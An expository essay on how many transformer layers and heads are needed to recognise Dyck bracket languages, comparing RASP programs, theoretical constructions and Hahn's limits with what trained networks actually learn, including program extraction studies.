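Yang and colleagues cite a proof that a one-layer transformer can't recognise Dyck languages unless its size grows at least in proportion to the input. We can show this for Dyck-1 with an argument like the one Yehudai and colleagues used for the most frequent token. (This version is new.) Take a string that starts with "(", continues with m blocks of four brackets, and ends with ")". One person chooses the outer two brackets of every block, and another chooses the inner two. Each pair is either "(" then ")" or the reverse:

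| Outer pair | Inner pair | Block | Lowest balance in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | (()) | 1 |
| | ) ( |() | 1 |
| ) ( | | )()( | 0 |
| ) ( | ) ( | ))(( | −1 |

Every block starts and ends with a balance of 1, so the string fails only if both people reversed their pairs in the same block. To find out whether they did, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to m. In a one-layer network, they can communicate only through the heads at the last position, where the query is always the same, so the heads' total capacity has to grow with the length of the string.

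This is no obstacle at the lengths in the 2021 experiments, because a string of 100 tokens has room for 24 blocks, and a single 32-bit number could carry 24 bits. So the theorem justifies the second layer for long strings, but doesn't show that a one-layer network of ordinary width must fail on short ones.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that one layer fails even on short strings of Reset-Dyck-1, a variant in which the symbol # cancels everything before it. Networks with one layer and only a causal mask got 45.1 per cent of strings right, and networks with two layers got them all. In the first layer, # has the same key and value whatever came before it, so it can't cancel the right amount.

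### Matching each closer to its opener

With several kinds of bracket, the total balance still must not go negative, but each closer must also be of the same kind as its opener. The difficulty is finding that opener. Weiss and colleagues do it by numbering the brackets at each depth. An opener's depth is the balance just after it, and a closer's is the balance just before it, so that partners have the same depth. On "(())()" the program computes:

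| | ( (0) | ( (1) | ) (2) | ) (3) | ( (4) | ) (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balance** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Depth** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Number at that depth** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Position of its opener** | | | 1 | 0 | | 4 |

Openers and closers alternate at each depth in a legal string, so a closer's partner is the bracket at the same depth whose number is one lower. The last closer is number 4 at depth 1, so it selects number 3, the opener at position 4.

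The 2021 paper prints the numbers as [1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3], but the last 3 must be a slip, since the paper's own code gives 4. With a 3, the last closer would be paired with number 2 at depth 1, which is another closer.

The whole program needs four layers:

| Layer | Heads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Counts openers and closers so far, which gives the depth |
| 2 | 2 | Numbers the brackets at each depth |
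| 3 | 1 | Copies each closer's opener to it, so that the MLP can compare their kinds |
| 4 | 1 | Looks for an earlier mismatch or negative balance |

For the input "([)]", layer 3 brings "[" to the closer ")", the MLP marks a mismatch, and the labels are PPFF. The numbering in layer 2 uses selector_width, which takes two heads because the program doesn't assume a BOS token. The predicted size is therefore (4, 2), or (4, 1) with a BOS token.

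Only the program's list of matching pairs depends on the number of bracket kinds. Adding a kind enlarges the embedding and the MLP's comparison, but it doesn't add a head or a layer. The program also doesn't limit the nesting depth.

### select_best

Matching each closer to the most recent opener at its own depth would be simpler than numbering the brackets, but RASP's select can't single out the latest of several candidates. Weiss and colleagues therefore consider a hypothetical operation called select_best, which takes a selector and a table of scores and keeps only the highest-scoring selected position in each row.

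Here the scores are position numbers. The last closer in "(())()" has two earlier openers at its depth, at positions 0 and 4, and select_best keeps position 4. The program no longer needs layer 2 or its two heads, so its size falls to (3, 1).

Softmax can do this with graded scores, like those in D-RASP. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, give explicit scores for a similar search. For strings of length n with nesting depth at most D, the score between positions i and j is

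20D² (d_i · d_j) + 2o_j + j/n

where o_j is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer, and d_i and d_j are points on a unit circle that encode depth. The dot product is 1 when the depths are equal and lower by more than 1/(10D²) when they aren't. A wrong depth therefore costs more than 2 points and being a closer costs exactly 2, while a later position gains at most 1. An opener at the right depth always beats everything else, and among those openers the latest wins.

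The margin between candidates is small, since each step along the string adds only 1/n. With 100 tokens, the head needs an inverse temperature of 1,000 to turn one step into a lead of 10, and longer strings need a higher one.

### What the 2021 experiments tested

For Dyck-2, Weiss and colleagues trained networks of size (3, 1), the prediction with select_best. They didn't train any at (4, 2), the size that pure RASP predicts. These were the average accuracies over four runs:

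| Network | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted size** | 99.3% at (2, 1) | 99.7% at (3, 1) |
| **One layer fewer** | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| **One layer fewer, twice the heads** | 96.4% | 94.1% |

The predicted sizes are clearly big enough, and the 99.7 per cent accuracy with three layers suggests that pure RASP's fourth layer is unnecessary in practice. The drops in accuracy from removing a layer are much harder to interpret, because accuracy fell by 77 percentage points on reversal but by less than one on Dyck-2.

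This is partly because an incomplete method can get most labels right. If a network computes only the balance, it labels "())(" as PTFT, getting only the last of the four labels wrong. It makes mistakes only where the balance has fallen below zero and then returned to zero or more. The data was biased towards legal prefixes, which probably made such positions less common. Weiss and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a balance-only rule, so we can't tell whether 96.9 per cent is much better.

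The same uncertainty applies to Dyck-2 with two layers. Such a network can compute depths and then compare each closer with its opener, but this leaves no attention layer to pass information about a mismatch to later positions.

As with reversal, per-token accuracy is a poor guide to whole-string accuracy. If errors were independent, a network with 99.7 per cent per-token accuracy would get 74 per cent of 100-token strings entirely correct, and one with 98.8 per cent would get only 30 per cent. But errors probably cluster, because a network that misses one invalid bracket may get every later label wrong. If all the errors fell in a few strings, a network with 98.8 per cent per-token accuracy could get nearly 99 per cent of strings entirely correct.

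Scoring whole strings can reveal much larger differences. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) counted a string as correct only if the network predicted the possible next brackets at every position. On Dyck-2, its two-layer network got 93.34 per cent of strings with 76 to 100 tokens right, but only 58.82 per cent of those with 102 to 126. If errors were independent, this drop would correspond to per-token accuracy falling from about 99.9 to 99.5 per cent.

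The last row of the table is a further reason for doubt. A two-layer network with two heads and a doubled embedding can do anything its one-head counterpart can, yet it averaged 94.1 per cent against 98.8. That gap of nearly five points must come from training, and it is five times the drop we might otherwise attribute to the missing layer. One failed run could explain the gap, since three networks at 99.8 per cent and one at 77 would give the same average.

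So the Dyck experiments support the predictions as upper bounds, but they are poor evidence that the last layer is necessary.

### Why Hahn's theorem doesn't rule this out

These programs seem to contradict a well-known result by Hahn (2019). *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* proves that transformers with hard attention can't recognise Dyck-2, and the proof rules out even Dyck-1.

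In Hahn's model, a hard-attention head attends only to the position with the highest score, and ties go to the earliest. Hahn shows that fixing some well-chosen tokens can make all the heads attend to them. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining tokens, however long the string is. If the string begins with many opening brackets and ends with many closing brackets, the tokens in between still determine whether it is balanced, so the network ignores tokens that matter.

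Each row of a RASP selector can select many positions, and aggregate averages over all of them. The Dyck programs count brackets this way in their first layer. Selectors resemble hard attention because they are true/false, but under Hahn's rule, a hard-attention head that gave every bracket the same score would copy only the first one.

Hahn also shows that, with softmax attention, changing one token of an n-token input, other than the last, changes the vector at the final position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. As strings get longer, a fixed network therefore can't keep assigning high probability to the correct closing bracket, and its cross-entropy on Dyck-2 remains above the optimum by some constant. This doesn't limit accuracy, because cross-entropy penalises a low probability on the correct bracket even when the network ranks it first.

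But the RASP programs have the same 1/n problem, because the MLP needs weights that grow with n to separate an average of −1/n from zero. It's more accurate to say that each program describes a family of networks, one for each maximum length, than a single network that works at all lengths.

Layer normalisation, which RASP leaves out, offers a way around this. It rescales (0.01, −0.01) and (0.5, −0.5) to the same vector, (1, −1), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So later layers can still detect the sign of a balance after it has been divided by a large n. Yao and colleagues point out that normalisation can magnify small differences by a factor proportional to n, which violates an assumption in Hahn's proof.

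### Other layer counts

Yao and colleagues also showed that hard attention is enough if the nesting depth has a limit D, but their construction then takes D + 1 layers with three heads each. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side and is paired with it if the two match. On "(())()", the first layer pairs positions 1 and 2, and positions 4 and 5. The second layer pairs positions 0 and 3, which are now neighbours, and the third checks that nothing is left over. The construction also needs numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and they prove that every hard-attention network needs this, even when D = 2.

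Their softmax network needs only two layers because it computes all the depths at once, then uses the scores given above to find the last open bracket. However, it predicts the next bracket of a legal string. It can also handle unlimited depth, given extra inputs such as the length n.

*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) removes both the depth limit and the position encodings, using five layers to recognise Dyck-k and three to generate it. The width grows only with the logarithm of k. The recognition network closely resembles the RASP program with select_best. In its fourth layer, each closer attends to the nearest opener at the right depth, and the fifth layer checks for earlier errors. The first three layers do the preparation that the RASP program does in one, because the network must compute positions from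 the BOS token and computes the depths of openers and closers in separate single-head layers.

| Construction | Task | Layers | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, pure RASP | Label every prefix | 4 | Unlimited |
| Weiss and colleagues, with select_best | Label every prefix | 3 | Unlimited |
| Yao and colleagues, hard attention | Recognise | D + 1 | Up to D |
| Yao and colleagues, softmax | Predict the next bracket | 2 | Up to D |
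| Hayakawa and Sato | Recognise | 5 | Unlimited |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Predict the next bracket | 3 | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" assumes that precision grows with the input, because a fixed number of bits can't store an unlimited depth.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) assumes that the greatest nesting depth a transformer can handle in one pass is proportional to its number of layers. That fits Yao and colleagues' hard-attention network, which removes one level of nesting per layer, but not the networks that count. Fixed precision isn't enough to justify the assumption either. According to the paper, p-bit numbers limit the distinguishable nested states to the order of 2^p, which is 65,536 for 16 bits, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of layers.

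Trained networks don't seem to need a layer for each level of nesting. Yao and colleagues trained networks with one head and one to ten layers on eight kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. With two or more layers, accuracy on closing brackets was nearly perfect for strings of up to 700 tokens. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, it stayed that high only in networks that received each token's position as a single number proportional to that position, rather than as learned vectors or sine waves.

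### How trained networks find the opener

Ebrahimi and colleagues found attention patterns much like the one that select_best describes. Their networks had two layers with four heads each and predicted the next bracket. In the second layer of a network with a BOS token, one head put nearly all its attention on the last unclosed bracket, or on the BOS token if there was none. A program with a stack would look up the same thing. The pattern appeared in every string at the lengths seen in training, but it became less reliable on longer strings as accuracy fell.

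But their networks without a BOS token almost never showed the pattern on Dyck-2, even on strings of 40 to 50 tokens, where their accuracy was close to perfect. They must have solved the short strings some other way, which didn't extend to longer ones. Accuracy fell to 14.52 per cent on strings of 76 to 100 tokens.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many two-layer networks on Dyck languages of limited depth. Even with a BOS token, the second-layer attention patterns differed widely between networks with at least 97 per cent accuracy. The patterns typically didn't look like a stack.

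They also worked out that if the first layer passes on only the kind and depth of each bracket, such a network instead needs the contributions of an opener and its closer to cancel in the second layer. Otherwise, inserting enough matched pairs into a string would swamp the information about the brackets that are still open. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including a uniform one. For example, each opener can add a vector for its kind and depth, and its closer can subtract the same vector. After "([]", the square brackets have cancelled and only the vector for a round bracket at depth 1 remains, so an MLP can tell that ")" may come next.

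This network never looks up an individual opener, so it needs neither select_best nor numbered brackets. However, it is only reliable on legal strings. In "(][)", all four vectors cancel, just as they would for a balanced string, although the second bracket was already a mistake. A network for the PTF task would need another way to catch that mistake.

Cancellation also seems to matter for longer strings. Wen and colleagues found that networks whose attention came closer to the balance condition generalised better, and that penalising departures from it during training improved accuracy on strings longer than those in the training data.

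## Do trained transformers run the written program?

A transformer of the size predicted from a RASP program can get every output right without running that program. Transformers can represent RASP programs at least closely. With ordinary training, they sometimes learn these programs, but on many tasks they learn another method that works.

### Training on the program's attention patterns

Tracr's compiled networks show that weights for RASP programs exist, but Tracr builds each network around its program. Weiss and colleagues used attention supervision to test whether an ordinary transformer could implement the same programs. For double histograms, sorting and most-freq, they added a penalty to the usual loss equal to 100 times the squared difference between the network's attention and the program's selectors.

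| Task | Outputs only, best of four networks | With attention supervision, one network |
|---|---|---|
| **Double histogram** | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| **Sorting** | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| **Most-freq** | 95.99% | 99.9% |

The supervised networks' attention heatmaps also looked like the programs' selectors. So ordinary transformers can approximate the written programs, and training with this supervision can find weights that do so.

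The most-freq result suggests the written program is a good solution that ordinary training misses. But the supervised network trained for 250 epochs and the others for only 100, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Weiss and colleagues say the supervised networks reached high accuracy much earlier than epoch 250, but they don't say when. They also didn't train a network on outputs alone for 250 epochs, which would have shown whether longer training explains the gain.

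The network trained with supervision sorted less accurately than the one trained without it, even though its alphabet had only 52 symbols instead of 100. The program's tie-break may be part of the reason, because a single first-layer head can't express it exactly. The published heatmap doesn't test this, since its input has twelve different letters and therefore no ties.

Attention supervision also leaves much of the network unconstrained. The most-freq network had six heads, but the program uses only four, so the other two had no target. The penalty didn't control what the heads copied or what the MLPs computed.

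### Comparing attention patterns

Weiss and colleagues also looked for the programs' attention patterns in networks trained on outputs alone:

| Task | Best accuracy | Does the attention match the program? |
|---|---|---|
| **Histogram with BOS** | 100% | Yes |
| **Reversal** | 99.99% | Partly |
| **Histogram without BOS** | 99.97% | No |
| **Double histogram** | 99.58% | No |
| **Sorting** | 99.96% | No |
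| **Most-freq** | 95.99% | No |
| **Dyck-1** | 99.67% | No |
| **Dyck-2** | 99.85% | No |

In the reversal network, the second head matched the program, but the first seemed to compute the length in another way. Five of the six networks without a match had accuracies above 99.5 per cent, so they had apparently learned other methods.

Heatmaps are weak evidence about algorithms because they don't show what a head copies. Suppose a letter occurs w times, and a head attends equally to those w copies and the BOS token §. If the head averages a marker that is 1 at § and 0 elsewhere, as RASP's histogram program does, it gets 1/(1 + w). If it averages one-hot letters instead, the entry for that letter is w/(1 + w). The two heatmaps are identical, and an MLP can recover w from either number. Uniform attention is even less informative, since both inventory-based counting and bucket sort can start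 with it.

Heatmaps can also make similar algorithms look different. Huang and colleagues trained a network on brackets nested up to two deep, and its head gave openers and closers unequal weights. Later steps compensated, and the network still compared the numbers of openers and closers so far.

Some attention has almost no effect on the output. Huang and colleagues also trained a network with 16 heads to find the most frequent symbol in a string. When they replaced the output of all but one head with constants, the network still gave the same answer on 98 per cent of inputs. A better test of whether a network runs an algorithm is therefore to change parts of the network and see whether its predictions change.

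### Transformers that convert into Python

Another approach restricts the network so that its program can be read directly from its weights. In the Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues, each attention head reads its keys from one named variable, its queries from one and its values from one. A matching rule in each head pairs every query value with a single key value. Each head and MLP writes its result to its own part of the residual stream, so results never mix.

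Gradient descent can't adjust these discrete choices directly, so Friedman and colleagues give each option a probability and train the network on random, softened choices. They sharpen the choices by gradually lowering a temperature from 3 to 0.01, then keep the most likely option for each. The resulting Python program computes exactly the same function as the network.

They trained these models on the 2021 tasks, with inputs of up to 16 tokens for brackets and 8 for the rest. Apart from the histogram tasks, the best models were:

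| Task | RASP's predicted size | Best learned program | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversal** | (2, 1) | (3, 8) | 99.79% |
| **Sorting** | (2, 1) | (3, 8) | 99.83% |
| **Most-freq** | (3, 2) | (3, 8) | 75.69% |
| **Dyck-1** | (2, 1) | (3, 8) | 99.30% |
| **Dyck-2** | (3, 1) with select_best | (3, 4) | 99.09% |

The learned sizes aren't minimum sizes. Friedman and colleagues tried only two or three layers, with four or eight heads per layer, so their search could not have found a one-head model. They also found a two-layer sorting program with four heads per layer that was more than 99 per cent accurate.

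That sorting program is about 300 lines long and relies on rules of thumb. At early positions, one of its heads looks for a 1, and at most later positions it looks for a 4. If it finds a 1, the program becomes more likely to output 1 near the start of the list. This works fairly well because small numbers usually end up near the start, but it has little in common with counting how many tokens are smaller.

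The Dyck-2 program also contains a partial rule for detecting mismatched brackets. One head copies the previous bracket to each position, and an MLP flags pairs such as "(}", where an opener comes directly before the wrong closer. A head in the next layer then passes the flag on to later positions. The rule catches many mistakes but misses the one in "({}}", where a matched pair separates the opener from the wrong closer.

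Learned programs can be readable but long. The learned reversal program has 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic clean-up, whereas the RASP version has one. The learned programs also performed poorly on larger tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and alphabet size to 16, in the hardest case they were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers.

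### Why training misses a short program

Friedman and colleagues blame most of these failures on optimisation, because their restricted networks can represent better programs than training finds. They tested this on reversal by writing a two-layer program with one head per layer. It works like the RASP program, except that the first head gets the length by copying the position of the end-of-sequence token.

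They then set parts of a network to this solution and trained the rest, with inputs of up to 16 letters from an alphabet of 16. The parts they could set by hand were the variables that each component reads and the two heads' matching rules. Training always had to find the MLP's internal weights and the output layer. Each row shows the accuracy of three runs:

| Parts set by hand | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
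| **None** | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| **All** | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| **All except the variables the MLP reads** | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| **All except the first head's matching rule** | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| **All except the variables the first head reads** | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| **All except the second head's matching rule** | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| **All except the variables the second head reads** | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

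Training could usually fill in the arithmetic but rarely the attention, which makes sense because the second head's rule is useful only once the first head and the MLP supply the right position. One run reached 99.1 per cent without the first head's matching rule, so Friedman and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that one randomly initialised attention component is enough to make training fail.

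The experiment is good evidence about reversal, but sorting has an additional obstacle. The written sorting program needs each token to select every smaller token, and a rule that pairs each query value with one key value can't easily express this. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several key values per query value in preliminary experiments, performance was similar and the programs were harder to understand.

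Ordinary transformers of the predicted size learned reversal almost perfectly, so a large part of the difficulty also seems to come from making every choice discrete. Other transformers have since been designed to be readable, including Adaptive Transformer Programs (Lai-Dang et al., 2025) and the Discrete Transformer (Zhang et al., 2026).

### Extracting a program from an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues instead start with ordinary GPT-2-style transformers and translate them into D-RASP after training. Individual dimensions of the residual stream usually have no clear meaning because every layer adds to the same vector. The translation separates these contributions by giving each route through the network its own variable.

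A program starts with two variables, the one-hot token and position. A first-layer head can average both, which adds two more variables. Heads in the next layer can average all the variables so far, and so on up the network.

The program grows quickly with depth. Four heads per layer add four averaged copies of every existing variable. Splitting the MLP into functions of one variable each then doubles the total, so every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the D-RASP program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

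Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by pruning in stages. They first prune whole connections between heads and MLPs, then split the surviving connections into separate routes and prune those, and finally prune individual selectors. Each connection has a gate that can replace the information passing through it with a constant. If the predictions barely change, the program doesn't need that information. Training adjusts the gates and constants together to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's.

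During pruning, they also make layer normalisation linear by dividing each vector by a fixed number instead of one that depends on the vector's entries.

The last step replaces the remaining matrices and MLPs, where possible, with simple operations from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34 per cent of the select operations and 19 per cent of the MLPs. Someone has to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs.

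An extraction succeeds if the program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. If any prediction differs, the whole input counts as a mismatch. The program is compared with the network's predictions rather than the correct answers, so it also has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to extract short programs mainly from networks that still worked on the longer inputs. This follows a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best:

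| | Generalised | Generalised and yielded a program | Didn't generalise | Didn't generalise but yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic tasks** | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| **Formal languages** | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the networks didn't generalise were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. For several of the other tasks, Huang and colleagues also kept networks that generalised badly, and none of those yielded a program either.

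The link between generalising and yielding a program was weaker when they retrained networks from ten random starting points on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but these weren't all the same networks. On the task of finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved bit strings, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. On reversal, nine yielded programs and eight generalised. On one of the copying tasks, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

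The link may exist because networks behave erratically on lengths they can't handle, which a short program can't reproduce. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. When they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, extraction became possible for three of the six. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once layer normalisation was linear, so erratic behaviour on long inputs explains only some of the failures.

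Pruning reduced the one-layer and four-layer networks for the most frequent symbol task to the same three-line program. The program averages the one-hot tokens with uniform attention, uses each symbol's share as its score, and applies softmax. It doesn't need to convert shares into counts, because the most frequent symbol also has the largest share. All ten retrained one-layer networks yielded the same program.

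The task is much easier than most-freq, which requires the whole ranking. Still, three of the larger network's four layers were unnecessary.

### Sorting by finding the next number

The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted differs from the 2021 program partly because the task is different. Their network outputs the sorted list one number at a time, as in the later sorting studies described above, and its lists contain no repeated numbers.

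The extracted program has five lines and comes from a network with one layer and one head. Its selector gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the head's average is mostly the next larger number. An elementwise operation then picks the largest entry in that average. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the steps are:

| Current token | Larger numbers in the list | Next output |
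|---|---|---|
| **Separator** | (the head attends to the smallest number) | 4 |
| **4** | 9, 10, 15 | 9 |
| **9** | 10, 15 | 10 |
| **10** | 15 | 15 |
| **15** | none | end of sequence |

When no larger number exists, the head spreads its attention widely, and the elementwise operation turns this into the signal to stop. Unlike the 2021 program, this one never computes a number's position in the sorted list. The selector's graded scores matter because a true/false selector for "larger than" would give 10 and 15 the same weight.

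Retraining gave similar results. All ten networks yielded programs, and their matrices had an average correlation of 0.96. However, after the final simplification, the program was only just a good enough match for the original network, agreeing with it on 90 per cent of inputs. The program sorted 90 per cent of lists correctly, while the network sorted about 98 per cent of short lists and all longer ones correctly.

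### Counting brackets with the BOS token

The depth-4 Dyck task uses one kind of bracket nested up to four deep. The network is given only legal strings and must predict which symbols may come next. Huang and colleagues extracted a four-line program from a network with one layer and two heads. The program uses only one of the heads, which attends equally to all tokens so far and returns the shares that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the BOS token.

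An MLP then compares these shares. BOS occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much a single token contributes to the average. The MLP allows another opener if the share of openers minus the share of closers is less than four times the share of BOS. It allows a closer if openers outnumber closers, and it allows the string to end if the two are equal:

| String so far | BOS share | Openers minus closers | "(" allowed? | ")" allowed? | End allowed? |
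|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **((** | 1/3 | 2/3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **((((** | 1/5 | 4/5 | No | Yes | No |
| **(())** | 1/5 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The 2021 Dyck-1 program and the extracted one both count opening and closing brackets. The extracted program lacks the second layer that checks for earlier mistakes, because its network was trained only on legal strings.

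The program for brackets nested up to 12 deep is longer but also works by counting. It comes from a four-layer network and uses only the first layer.

### Reversal with the predicted size but another method

Huang and colleagues' reversal network has two layers with one head each, the size that RASP predicts. But the program they extracted reverses the input without computing its length or any mirror positions. In the first layer, each input position copies the token before it. The second layer finds the current token's earlier occurrence in the input and retrieves the token stored there.

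Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and then a separator. At the separator, the stored token is 9, so the network writes 9. It then finds the earlier 9, where the stored token is 6, and writes 6. It continues this way until it reaches 14, where the stored token is BOS, and then stops.

This method works because every token in the input is different. If 6 occurred twice, the method wouldn't determine which 6 to continue from. The written program doesn't have this problem because it finds tokens by position. So even a network of exactly the predicted size, with nearly perfect accuracy, can run a different algorithm from the written program.

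For copying without repeated tokens, by contrast, Huang and colleagues extracted from a trained network the same mechanism that Zhou and colleagues had already proposed as a RASP program. The first layer again stores the previous token at each position. The second finds the position where the stored token equals the current one, and copies the token at that position. For example, if 23 follows 14 in the input, then after writing 14 the network finds the position that has 14 before it and writes 23. This is much stronger evidence than a similar heatmap, because the extracted program also specifies what each head copies, and its predictions match the network's on 94 per cent of inputs.

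A network's algorithm can also change during training without visibly affecting accuracy. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from two stages of one training run on a copying task, in which single tokens may repeat within a string but pairs of neighbouring tokens don't. Both networks copied more than 99 per cent of long strings correctly. The earlier one matched the two tokens of a pair with separate selectors and added their scores. The later one first used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable, then matched on that.

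### Where extraction falls short

Five of the formal-language networks were perfect on inputs of up to 150 tokens but didn't yield programs, because extraction makes layer normalisation linear and their predictions depended on the ordinary kind. One had learned brackets nested up to three deep. Extraction worked for depths of two, four and 12, which suggests that the problem was with that network rather than the language. Another had learned a language that C-RASP can't express, so the lack of a short program was less surprising.

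A program can also lose accuracy in the final simplification. Two of the published programs matched their networks on more than 90 per cent of inputs after pruning, but on only 80 and 86 per cent after Huang and colleagues substituted operations from their library, which made the programs shorter and easier to read.

Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the program describes everything in the network, because pruning finds a part that is sufficient to reproduce the predictions. If a network has two mechanisms that do the same job, pruning may remove one of them, and the program won't show that it existed.

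All the networks were also small, with at most four layers and a width of 256, and each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program. They haven't yet tried to extract programs from one, but they suggest it might contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found the copying program's mechanism in language models too.
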